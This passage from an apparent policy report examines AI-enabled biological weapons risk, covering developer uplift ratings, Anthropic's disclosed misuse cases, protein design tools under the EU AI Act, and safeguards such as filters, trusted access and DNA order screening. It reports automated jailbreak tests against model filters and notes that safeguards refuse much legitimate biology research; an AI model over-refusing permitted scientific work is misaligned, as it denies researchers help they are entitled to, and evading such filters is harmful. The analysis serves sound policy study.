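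The newest trial does little to reduce this uncertainty. In November 2026 the AI company Reflection reported a small trial of its model Beam in the *Beam Model Technical Report*. Beginners had five hours to write a plan for a biological weapon using only their assigned model, either Beam or the Chinese model Kimi K3. Reflection found no statistically significant difference between the two groups and concluded that neither model offers material uplift to a beginner.

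The first finding is unsurprising with so few participants, one of whom was an extreme outlier. The trial's design doesn't support the second. Every participant had a model, so the trial didn't measure what a beginner can plan with a search engine alone, and it would have given the same result if both models were equally dangerous. Reflection wanted to know what releasing Beam would add to the existing danger. That is a reasonable question for one company, but a regulator also needs to know how large the existing danger is. Reflection has started laboratory trials for more capable models, and these should be more informative.

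### Developers' assessments in 2026

The main evidence on the models of late 2026 is what developers publish about their own tests, usually in a system card, a long report that accompanies a release. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI executives expected upcoming models to trigger the high-risk class for biological weapons in the company's safety framework. Anthropic's cards give the clearest sequence of judgements because they use two thresholds that roughly match the Code's two dangers.

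A model has "CB-1" capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It has "CB-2" capabilities if it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons of this kind. The tests for these capabilities include automated tasks and assessments by people.

Anthropic's 2025 models were far from being able to help a skilled user with dangerous research. The company still put stricter protections on Opus 4 as a precaution, because the results were improving. These safeguards were meant mostly to stop beginners from recreating known weapons.

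In June 2026, Anthropic judged that its mid-sized model, Sonnet 5, gave only limited help to people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons. It concluded that the larger Mythos 5 had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2, though it called the CB-2 finding "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic sells the same model to the general public as Fable 5, with safeguards that block a wide range of biological research questions, including many with legitimate uses.

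Later releases have had similar ratings. Anthropic treated Opus 5, from July, as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, reached the same conclusion "with some uncertainty", and the company kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from November, Anthropic still offers a protected public version and a less restricted one for approved organisations.

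A model rated below CB-2 can still meet the Code's description of the risk, which is that a model significantly lowers barriers or significantly increases impact. In August Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift, meaning abilities that person couldn't find anywhere else. By that account, Fable 5 without its safeguards already meets the Code's description, although it hasn't reached Anthropic's higher threshold.

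These judgements deserve weight because Anthropic can test versions without safeguards and outsiders mostly can't. They also involve a lot of discretion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company had updated its threshold for new weapons by August, so the June and September ratings may use slightly different standards. In an outside review of the September rating, MCNAIR pointed out that the rating depends heavily on labour-intensive evaluations. These are slow to repeat for each new model and hard for anyone else to check.

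Comparison between companies is harder still. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 report by a group of experts, finds that developers use different methods, comparison groups and reporting formats. It recommends a standard format for reporting uplift. It also notes that evaluations focus on the public version of a model and less consistently cover versions for approved customers, which often have fewer safeguards.

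### The misuse Anthropic disclosed in September 2026

Test results show what a model could do for an attacker, but not whether anyone is trying to use one for an attack. In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases in which people had used Claude for research that could support the development of biological weapons. To Anthropic's knowledge, no company had disclosed such evidence before.

The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they meant harm. Research of this kind can lead to vaccines and medicines as well as weapons. The combination of the subject and other signs worried the company. The users had got around its ban on customers in certain countries, and some had hidden what they were working on. In one case the research appeared civilian on paper but was due to take place at a military institute. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence,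 told the New York Times that he didn't know whether that research was meant for weapons (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*).

Claude's contribution varied across the five cases. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with it over several weeks, but filters kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judged the help limited and mostly clerical. Another user had the much stronger Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The filters had little effect in two other cases because they target known weapons and this research concerned new compounds. None of the five cases involved the most capable models, Fable and Mythos.

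The disclosure is good evidence that trained researchers with government links want American frontier models enough to break the rules to get them. This is relevant to the Code's second danger, greater impact, and somewhat weakens the objection that skilled groups don't need AI. Nobody in the five cases was a beginner, so the disclosure isn't evidence about beginners.

It also doesn't measure uplift. Nobody knows how the same scientists would have fared with only a search engine and their colleagues, and writing a grant application in an hour saves time without necessarily making anything more dangerous. Anthropic says the cases, which it picked because they were unusual, don't show an imminent biological threat from Claude's help. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

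Anthropic said it couldn't determine the users' intent, but two reviewers of the report assumed that it was harmful. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who read the report before publication, spoke of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. He may turn out to be right. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist, saw real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly seeking this help.

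### Would duties on models reduce the danger?

The September cases also bear on the fourth premise. The most serious objection to it is that a user whom one company turns away can go to another. If every refusal only sends the user elsewhere, a strict company loses business without making anyone safer. Anthropic found that some people whose requests Claude refused took them to more permissive models. One operator whose accounts Anthropic closed was back within days.

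Someone blocked by a model's safeguards usually gets worse help elsewhere, though. The researcher whom the filters confined to older models got mostly clerical help, while a stronger model might have contributed real expertise. Safeguards can be useful without stopping everyone, as long as the best model still available to an attacker is noticeably worse.

This is the best argument for imposing legal duties instead of relying on each company's goodwill. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, stresses that Anthropic blocked these users voluntarily, and she sees no legal guardrails against such use. She overlooks the EU's duties on the most capable models, but she is right that nothing obliged rival companies to refuse the same requests. The dashboard scores from Emmerson and colleagues suggest that voluntary restraint is uneven. A common duty would bring the least strict providers closer to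 the strictest, at least among those that sell in Europe.

Regulation would do much less about models whose weights are already public. Once anyone can download a model that gives beginners significant help, safeguards on newer models of similar ability no longer keep that help from a determined person. For known weapons, then, regulation mainly delays access to such help, from when the first closed model has a dangerous ability until the first open model does. For new weapons, which take rare expertise, regulation may achieve more, because the most capable models are the ones worth restricting and only a few companies make them.

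## AI-assisted design of biological agents

A skilled group trying to develop a new biological weapon might get more help from a biological design tool than from a chatbot. These tools are models trained on data such as protein sequences to predict or propose biological molecules. In *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, Smith, Rose and colleagues call them narrow but highly capable. Because they are narrow, the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models may not apply to them.

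### What a design tool does

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists write the chain as a row of letters, so a model can learn from billions of proteins much as a language model learns from text. The protein model learns to fill in hidden parts of a protein rather than predict the next piece.

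ESM3, an AI model that EvolutionaryScale announced in June 2024, works with a protein's sequence, shape and function together. A user enters some of this information, such as part of a sequence or a keyword for the function, and the model fills in the rest. Somebody still has to make the proposed protein and test it in a laboratory.

Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, used ESM3 to design a new green fluorescent protein, a harmless glowing protein that biologists use as a marker. According to EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3*, the team first tested 96 designs. Several glowed, including one that was very unlike any natural protein but 50 times dimmer than the natural versions. The team based a second batch of 96 on that design and found a protein that was about as bright as natural ones but shared only 58% of its sequence with its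 closest known relative. The team estimates that a difference this large is equivalent to more than 500 million years of natural evolution. Random guessing would practically never have found the protein, but the work also needed people who could make and measure 192 proteins and recognize that a dim one was worth developing.

Many uses of these tools are beneficial. Scientists have used earlier ESM models to improve antibodies and to predict the medical effects of mutations. BioNTech and InstaDeep adapted one to detect dangerous coronavirus variants, and it flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them. *Artificial Intelligence for Biology* (Ruiz Serra, Fortuna et al., 2026), a survey of 480 systems by the European Commission's research centre, also mentions better crops, industrial biotechnology and environmental monitoring. The survey mentions the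 design of biological systems that could be used for harm as well.

### More harm per attack

Chatbots mostly raise concern about lower barriers to entry, while design tools mostly raise concern about greater impact, the other danger in the Code. Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*, argues that some design tools could make an attack, or even a laboratory accident, far more devastating. A trained team might use these tools to avoid many rounds of trial and error, but a beginner wouldn't know which of the proposed proteins were any good or how to make them.

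A design tool may add to the risk even if few people can use it. In the invented example from the previous section, 20 attackers accounted for 10 expected deaths each, or 200 in all. If only two of them could use a design tool, but it made their attacks ten times as deadly, the expected toll would rise to 380. Those two would probably also be the most skilled of the 20 and so more likely to succeed, which would make the increase larger. Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, thinks that these tools may pose greater risks than chatbots and will probably need a separate policy response.

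### Do design tools add real risk today?

Researchers disagree about how much AI increases the risk of biological attacks. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) briefly reviews the debate and places *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel, Casper and colleagues, 2025) on the sceptical side. Peppin and colleagues consider today's tools highly capable but unlikely to increase the risk of a real attack, and they find few robust models for assessing that risk. The review lists Brent and McKelvey's *Contemporary AI Foundation Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) among works arguing that AI is highly likely to make malicious people significantly more capable.

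These two papers contradict each other less directly than their titles suggest. Brent and McKelvey write mainly about language models and argue that written guidance can convey more practical skill than sceptics assume. They could be right about chatbots while Peppin and colleagues are right about design tools.

Researchers disagree more clearly about how much a tool must help an attacker before it matters. Qureshi and colleagues read Peppin and colleagues as requiring a tool to change an attacker's prospects by itself. They reply, citing a 2020 mathematical model by Sandberg and Nelson, that making several steps of an attack somewhat easier also raises the chance of success. The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't show that the increase is large, especially while materials remain scarce.

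The reply also doesn't show that a given tool makes any step easier in practice. Qureshi and colleagues judged ESM3's usefulness to an attacker from its documentation, and they acknowledge that their ratings are subjective and not backed by measurements. The trials with beginners described in the previous section tested chatbots rather than design tools. A fair trial would give skilled teams a harmless design problem, let only half of them use the tool, and follow them through months of laboratory work. Without such evidence, the sceptics have the better case about design tools used on their own. But their paper dates from January 2025 and is less informative about tools that an AI agent can operate.

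### Agents that use design tools

Language models that carry out multi-step tasks with other software, known as agents, can do much of the work of operating biological design tools. They can choose a tool, prepare the input, interpret the result and decide what to try next. The contrast between beginners with chatbots and experts with design tools assumes that a person has to do this work. Connecting several tools also used to take a specialist. Hopkins points out that one biological model's output often suits another as input, so several narrow tools can do more together than any of them alone.

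AI agents can already do some laboratory research. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotech company Ginkgo Bioworks announced that GPT-5 had autonomously designed and run 36,000 biological experiments, as Asia Times' *Humanity isn't ready for AI's biological threat* reports. The model depended on Ginkgo's automated laboratory, which an attacker would not normally have, so the result is better evidence of what agents could do for a well-equipped programme than for a person working alone. Agents using design tools could save experts time and help less specialised people get useful results. Both groups would still need materials and a laboratory, and controls such as screening of synthetic DNA orders apply at that stage.

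When a language model is combined with a biological design tool, the AI Act covers only the language model. Since the Code requires testers to match a realistic attacker's skill and resources, they should probably connect the model to freely available design tools. But if somebody connects an old open-weight language model to an open design tool, no provider can notice it.

### Is a protein model "general-purpose"?

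Qureshi and colleagues use ESM3 to test whether the Act covers the design tool itself. Under the Act, only a general-purpose model can be classified as having systemic risk, however dangerous another model may be. Article 3(63) requires a general-purpose model to display "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be suitable for many different products. ESM3 easily meets the last condition, since other software can use its predictions for many purposes. It is less clear whether it meets the first two, because it can generate sequences and predict shapes and functions, but only for proteins, and the Act doesn't specify whether generality within one field is enough.

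The recitals offer support both for and against counting ESM3 as a general model. Recital 98 treats a model as general if it has at least a billion parameters and its developers trained it on a large amount of data that people did not have to label. The open version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters. Recital 99, however, gives models that generate text, audio, images or video as the typical example.

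The European Commission's guidelines set an indicative criterion for general-purpose models, which must have taken more than 10²³ FLOP to train and be able to generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines single out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News*, a legal update from July 2026, still gives the same compute threshold and much the same kinds of output.

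Hopkins argues that protein sequences are also a language, and that the guidelines do not expressly limit the word to human language. This reading seems strained, because the guidelines refer to language in the form of text or audio, and their reasons for singling it out fit human language much better. ESM3 accepts and predicts keywords from a fixed vocabulary, but users cannot converse with it. The guidelines also exclude models of the weather or of physical systems from the definition, even if trained with 10²⁴ FLOP.

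Her other argument is better. The criterion allows exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech is too narrow to be general-purpose even if it meets the criterion, and a model that doesn't meet it can still qualify if it is exceptionally general. The guidelines accept image generators, even though they produce only pictures, because they can produce a wide range of them. A protein model can also produce a huge variety of outputs, with uses from medicine to breaking down plastic. But people in almost any job can use pictures, and far fewer people can use proteins. The Commission could extend the exception to biology, but that would stretch it considerably.

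Annex XIII of the EU AI Act, which lists the criteria for designating models, mentions biological sequences. Qureshi and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that legislators had biological risk in mind. But the mention doesn't show that legislators meant to cover models that handle only such sequences, since it would still apply to general-purpose models that also handle them, such as a chatbot that can read DNA.

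Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not appear to regulate ESM3 in any meaningful way. Their conclusion is correct under the current guidelines, but these aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

### The error in the compute figure

One of the paper's supporting figures is wrong. Qureshi and colleagues write that even the smallest version of ESM3 took 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about ten times the Commission's threshold. Hayes and colleagues give that figure for the largest version:

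| Version of ESM3 | Parameters | Tokens processed in training | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with 10²³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, shorter training | 1.4 billion | about 80 billion | 6.72 × 10²⁰ | about 1/150 |
| Small, longer training | 1.4 billion | about 320 billion | 2.7 × 10²¹ | about 1/37 |
| Medium | 7.7 billion | about 550 billion | 2.47 × 10²² | about 1/4 |
| Large | 98.5 billion | about 1.8 trillion | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | about 11 times |

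The rule of thumb for training compute also shows the error. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens, it gives 6 × (1.4 × 10⁹) × (7.71 × 10¹¹), or about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Even that is too high, because 771 billion is the number of distinct tokens in the full data set, and the small versions processed fewer. The mistake may come from EvolutionaryScale's own *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, which gives the 771 billion figure for the open version.

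The correction strengthens the conclusion that the open version is outside the rules, but weakens Qureshi and colleagues' explanation, which presents the language requirement as the main obstacle. The open version fails both parts of the criterion, and without the language requirement it would still fall far short on compute. Only the largest version would then qualify, and its users have to go through the company's servers, which filter requests for safety. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), the threshold in the Commission's working paper was 10²² FLOP, which the medium version would have met but the open one would not.

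The argument from Recital 98 still applies, because it starts from the number of parameters, but it also looks weaker. A model the size of the open version would have to process about 12 trillion tokens in training to reach 10²³ FLOP. The small versions processed at most about 320 billion, which may not be the "large amount of data" the recital refers to.

The error also matters for the paper's claims about danger. Qureshi and colleagues focus on the open version because a malicious person could most easily copy it, yet they cite descriptions of ESM3 as a frontier model. Hayes and colleagues found that the larger versions did substantially better, especially on the hardest design problems. They also removed data on viruses and some dangerous organisms before training the open version, which made its predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins much less accurate. The correlation with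 laboratory measurements fell from 0.28 to 0.17 for viral proteins but hardly changed for other proteins (0.46 to 0.45). The outside experts the company consulted unanimously judged that the benefits of releasing the open version greatly outweighed the risks.

A small biological model trained on the right data might still be dangerous at 10²¹ FLOP, and a threshold chosen with chatbots in mind would not cover it. But the case for bringing ESM3 under the Act is stronger for its largest version, which Hopkins uses. She correctly gives that version's compute as about 10²⁴ FLOP, so her argument that only the language requirement keeps it out is unaffected.

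### Proposed remedies

Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies, which the EU could combine. The quickest is for the Commission to read "general-purpose" broadly enough to include ESM3 and then designate the model as having systemic risk. The Commission would have to show that ESM3's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII refers to the state of the art for each type of input and output, which might allow ESM3 to be compared with other protein models. The open version would compare poorly with the larger versions, and Biohub's *AI models* lists newer models from the same family. Designation would also have little immediate effect, since models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

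The authors would prefer the Commission to revise its guidelines as well. It could drop the language requirement, make an exception to it, or accept generality within a specialised field. Hopkins also wants general guidance, because case-by-case decisions could be inconsistent and would leave out any model that nobody brought to the AI Office's attention. Given the correct compute figures, a revision meant to cover the open version would also have to lower the compute threshold for biological models or add a test of their capabilities.

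A third remedy is to amend the Act so that the Commission could designate any model that meets the criteria in Annex XIII, whether or not it is general-purpose. This would take the longest, but it is the most honest remedy, because nobody would have to argue that a protein model is general-purpose in order to regulate it. Legislators would have to decide what counts as an advanced capability in biology.

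The fourth remedy lies outside the Act. The EU's export controls cover some biotechnology with both civilian and military uses, but not the weights of biological models. Adding the weights to the controls would restrict transfers abroad but would not prevent misuse inside the EU. The proposed European Biotech Act could require developers of biological tools to assess risks.

Broader rules could burden useful research. Hopkins answers that only the most powerful models would face the strictest duties and that the Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research. That exemption may not be clear enough to reassure a university that works with a company. The European Commission has reported that stakeholders need guidance on how the research exemptions apply.

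### The American threshold for biological models

The United States briefly had a reporting rule that covered AI models whether or not they were general-purpose. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on security and safety testing for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Both thresholds were to apply until the Commerce Department set its own definition.

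The biological threshold was the same number that the Commission later chose for general-purpose models, but the order applied it to models trained mostly on biological data, while the Commission applies it to models that generate language. The largest ESM3 model would have been at about 11 times the American threshold, and the open version well below it.

Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, written while the order was in force, found one protein model over the threshold, at about 6 × 10²³ operations, and more than a dozen others within a factor of ten of the threshold. It estimated that the compute used for such models had grown eight- to tenfold a year. At that rate, many more would soon have come under the rule. But a later, larger survey by Villalobos and Atanasov found that growth was rapid from 2017 to 2021 and then slowed notably.

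Epoch AI also noted that a language model trained with 10²⁵ operations could learn from every known protein sequence, about 7 billion of them, without coming under the order, because most of its training data would still be ordinary text. The Commission's criterion covers that model but not the pure protein model. A rule that used both tests would cover both models.

By April 2026, no equivalent for biosecurity had replaced the revoked order, according to *AI enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (2026), a research hackathon paper. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) has suggested a narrow law aimed at the worst outcomes. It would develop standards for evaluating AI models in biology, extend federal oversight of risky research to private companies and to work done only on computers, and set up a process for deciding which sensitive data sets need restricted access. Unlike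 the order and the Commission's guidelines, evaluation standards could apply as easily to small models as to large ones.

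## Controls on biological risk and what each one acts on

Standards for evaluating AI models in biology would help identify dangerous ones, but other controls are needed to make an attack less likely or less deadly. AI companies operate only some of those controls. A company can change what information its model contains, which questions it answers, who may use it and who can copy it. DNA suppliers, laboratories and health services affect what an attacker can do with the model's help.

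Each control addresses a different premise of the case for regulating models, or adds something that case left out.

| Control | What it changes | Law or code that asks for it | Part of the risk argument it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving hazardous data out of training | What the model knows | EU Code, as an option | Models supply knowledge that attackers lack |
| Refusals and filters | What the model will answer | EU Code, as an option | Models help more than a search engine does |
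| Identity checks and trusted access | Who may use the full model | EU Code, as an option | A few users have harmful motives |
| Security of the weights | Who can copy the model | AI Act, for models with systemic risk | Duties on companies reduce the danger |
| Screening of DNA orders | Who can obtain synthetic DNA | US policy for federally funded research, UK guidance, proposed EU Biotech Act | Attackers need materials as well as knowledge |
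| Laboratory rules | Which experiments go ahead, and how safely | US policy for federally funded research, among others | Attackers need facilities, and accidents happen |
| Disease surveillance | How far an outbreak spreads | Public health programmes, not AI law | A successful attack kills many people |

Under the Code, a provider can choose among data filtering, refusals and limits on access if the remaining risk is acceptable. California's SB 53 also leaves the choice open, but it requires large developers to publish how they reduce catastrophic risks and secure unreleased weights.

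### What the model knows

Before training a model, a developer can use software to flag texts or sequences related to dangerous subjects and remove them from the data. The developers of ESM3, an open protein model, did this, and the model lost accuracy mainly on viral proteins.

Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues ran a similar experiment on language models in 2025. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some of them on data without the texts most relevant to biological threats. The filtered models did about as well as the others on general tests but much worse on hazardous biology, and the difference persisted after a good deal of further training on hazardous text. But these models were small, and a frontier model might infer some of the missing knowledge from the ordinary biology in its training data.

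Filtering training data also removes information that biologists need for legitimate work. A model that never learned how mutations affect a virus is of little use to someone developing a vaccine. Filtering is also hard to undo for approved users, because the developer would have to train a separate version of the model.

One compromise is to restrict access to the data instead of deleting it. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes nine measures proposed by the research organisation RAND. The proposal's lead author, Steph Guerra, wants "tiered systems of access" so that legitimate scientists can get the data sets most open to misuse. Drug companies already keep much of their data private, so Guerra worries more about open data and tools from universities. Owens notes that restricting these could slow research.

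### What the model will answer

Refusals and filters leave the knowledge in the model and control when it appears in the output. A filter is usually a second, smaller model that reads the conversation and stops it if the subject looks dangerous.

Filters can block most attempts to get dangerous answers out of a model. In early 2025 Anthropic tested 10,000 machine-written attempts on a Claude model. Filters cut the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%, and they made the model refuse only 0.38 percentage points more of its ordinary traffic.

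That average doesn't show which users receive the extra refusals. If biologists sent 1% of the requests and received all the extra refusals, the model would refuse an additional 38% of their questions. The true share is unknown, but Anthropic's later safeguards for Fable 5 block a wide range of legitimate biological research.

The dashboard by Emmerson and colleagues also suggests that refusals matter, since models with similar hazardous knowledge differed enormously in how readily they shared it. But companies test their safeguards differently. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from June 2026, finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or how they compare across models. If one company reports blocking 95% of dangerous requests and another reports 99%, a regulator can't tell which is safer, because the second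 company may have tested requests that were easier to catch.

Filters also work only if they can detect the danger, and those aimed at known weapons had little effect in two of the cases Anthropic disclosed in September 2026.

### Who may use it

Trusted access is meant to spare scientists some of these refusals. The provider checks who a customer is and what the work is for, then gives approved institutions a version of the model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic offers the same model as Mythos and Fable, with different restrictions on each.

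Access controls can also considerably limit ordinary research. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs. Owens reports that the company did not offer protein design and some other biological research abilities for general use in its most capable model. Scientists without approval have to do without these abilities or use a weaker tool.

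Customer checks are more reliable for establishing where someone works than what they intend. The people in Anthropic's September cases were working scientists, so credentials alone wouldn't have distinguished them from other applicants. Strict checks also favour large, well-known institutions over small laboratories and independent researchers, who may find it harder to prove their work is legitimate.

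### Who can copy it

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) covers malicious people who have legitimate access to a model. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the provider's filters or customer checks.

The AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk. Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, signatories must decide which kinds of thieves to keep out. These must include at least insiders and non-government outsiders. Signatories must protect a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them.

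The chapter exempts a model that is less capable than some model anyone can already download. This seems reasonable, since stealing the exempt model would give a thief nothing that wasn't already free. But a model could be worse than the best open model at programming and mathematics and still be better at biology. A company that judged by general ability could therefore leave a model unprotected even though it posed a greater biological risk than the open one.

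Good security hardly hinders biologists, because it doesn't change what they can ask a model. But outsiders can't easily judge whether it works, since a company may not notice a theft and has little reason to disclose one.

### Open-weight models

A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up filters, customer checks and security, and can't rely on refusals, which users can train away. The main remaining control is what the developer kept out of the training data.

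The Code partly accounts for this by requiring safeguards to suit the way a provider releases its model, and one option is to withhold the weights at first. A provider that intends to publish the weights should therefore assess the model as if it had no refusals. If the risk is unacceptable without them, the provider has to remove the knowledge from the model or keep the weights private, because better refusal training won't fix the problem.

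Keeping models private would be a loss to biology. A university can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' data to a company, adapt it to the organism it studies, and repeat an analysis years later with the same version. A closed service may change or disappear before then. These benefits are a good reason to publish most models, but they don't make a model with dangerous biological abilities safer.

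One provider's caution can't keep dangerous capabilities from attackers if another developer openly releases a model that has them. Duties on closed models therefore mainly delay access, which gives governments time to strengthen controls that don't depend on which model an attacker uses.

### GovAI's recommendations on oversight

For models that providers still control, the AI Office needs to know whether the safeguards work. GovAI's October 2026 report on biological risk under the AI Act identifies three obstacles. Evaluations are hard to compare across companies, they cover versions for approved customers less consistently, and regulators see little of how companies monitor, pass on and respond to worrying findings before and after release.

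The report makes nine recommendations and gives five areas priority:

- evaluating the biological risks of trusted-access versions
- setting up processes for monitoring models after release, escalating findings and reporting incidents
- reporting how well safeguards perform and how robust they are against biological misuse
- linking each capability threshold to a named response
- reporting uplift in a standard format

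Tests of trusted-access versions would supply evidence that is clearly missing. But the provider has vetted their users, so the same test result may mean a lower risk than it would in a public product. A useful evaluation would have to cover the vetting as well as the model.

A company's promises would be easier to check if they named specific responses. The AI Office can verify that a company offers a model only to approved institutions, but almost anything could count as "strengthening our safeguards." A standard format for reporting uplift would help in a similar way, especially if it required every company to use the same comparison group.

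None of this sets a maximum acceptable risk, so a company could choose a lenient limit and still report it in the correct format. Some recommendations also need action by the AI Office, such as new guidance or a revised Code. SecureBio (2026) lists GovAI as a member of a consortium that won a contract to help the Office monitor CBRN risks from AI, so GovAI's advice comes from people who know the system well but also work for the regulator.

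### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Outside the AI model itself, specialists have put most effort into controlling the supply of made-to-order DNA. A researcher sends a sequence to a supplier, which makes the molecule and ships it. Suppliers that screen orders compare each one with a database of sequences from dangerous organisms. If they find a match, they check whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want the DNA. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* finds that recent policies agree on much of this, including identity checks for every customer.

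Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, trace the practice to the late 2000s, when suppliers began to screen voluntarily. By 2024 the major ones commonly did so, while smaller ones were inconsistent. Governments have since moved at different speeds:

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current position | Policy issued on 5 November 2026 | Guidance published in October 2024 | Biotech Act proposed in December 2025 |
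| Whom it binds | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | Nobody | If adopted, all businesses that make or sell synthetic nucleic acids in the EU |
| Maximum penalty | Loss of funding and up to five years' ineligibility | None | 5% of annual worldwide revenue |
| Next step | Full force in October 2027 | Possible legislation | Adoption expected in 2027 |

The American policy replaces a 2024 framework that relied mainly on suppliers to vouch for their own compliance. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by staff of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, explains that federally funded researchers will have to buy from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also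 confirm who their customers are, report suspicious orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop machines, which make DNA inside a laboratory, are also covered and must refuse jobs that a verified screener hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) adds that the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers.

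The policy's main weakness is that it doesn't bind privately funded laboratories, which perform an estimated 25% of human pathogen research in the US, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Many suppliers may screen everyone for convenience, but those with only private customers have little reason to. A future president could also revise the policy. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work.

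Congress could extend the duty to the whole market. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes S. 3741, a bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar that would have the Commerce Department require suppliers to screen orders and customers. The House has its own bipartisan bill. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers account for 30–40% of purchases worldwide. Since foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell to American buyers, Mehta and Hopkins think a US law could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders.

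The UK government recommends much the same checks but does not require them. Its *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* applies to everyone who buys or supplies the material in the country. Customers should declare orders that contain sequences of concern, and suppliers should ask them to update their details every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. Ministers were considering new legislation in August 2026, according to people familiar with the matter cited in a Bloomberg report, which The Star published as *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

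The EU proposal is the broadest of the three because it doesn't depend on who funds the research. The European Commission argues that differing or absent national rules weaken prevention and put companies that screen at a disadvantage. Member states would audit suppliers and enforce the rules. An advisory group would watch for emerging risks, including those from AI models in biology (White & Case, *EU Biotech Act*). In 2026, EU ministers agreed a negotiating position on a companion directive about genetically modified micro-organisms and organs (ESWI, *EU Ministers agree negotiating position on Biotech Act I directive*), but the screening rules are in a separate regulation.

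Screening looks cheap for what it might prevent. Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, cite a UK-focused analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. Any such figure depends on guesses about how likely an attack is and how many attempts screening would stop. The costs are easier to measure. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites £0.95 per gene-length order for checking that customers are legitimate, though it describes cost as a major barrier to adoption. Most biologists would hardly notice the checks, but those who study dangerous organisms would face more questions and some delays.

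There is less evidence on how many dangerous orders screening stops. Published research has found gaps in current screening, and developers of screening tools are working to close them. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set goals for 2030 that indicate how much remains to be done. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of suppliers to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests, without making DNA slow or expensive for legitimate customers to obtain. Their organisation, Sentinel Bio, funds work on screening, but they accept that screening may prove less robust than they hoped.

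### Laboratories and outbreaks

Laboratory rules set out which experiments researchers may do and what precautions they must take. They mostly affect people who work in the open, so they do more to prevent accidents, which the Code's definition also covers, than to stop a secret group. A US policy on federally funded research with dangerous pathogens had a mixed reception in the summer of 2026. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who support tighter regulation feared its vague wording would make the rules less clear. Under vague rules, a cautious university may stop legitimate research that the government never meant to forbid.

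Commercial laboratories also need attention now that AI agents can design experiments and have automated equipment run them. Monrad and colleagues plan to work on security at automated laboratories and at companies that do research under contract. These companies could check customers much as DNA suppliers do, and they would see more of a customer's project than those suppliers see.

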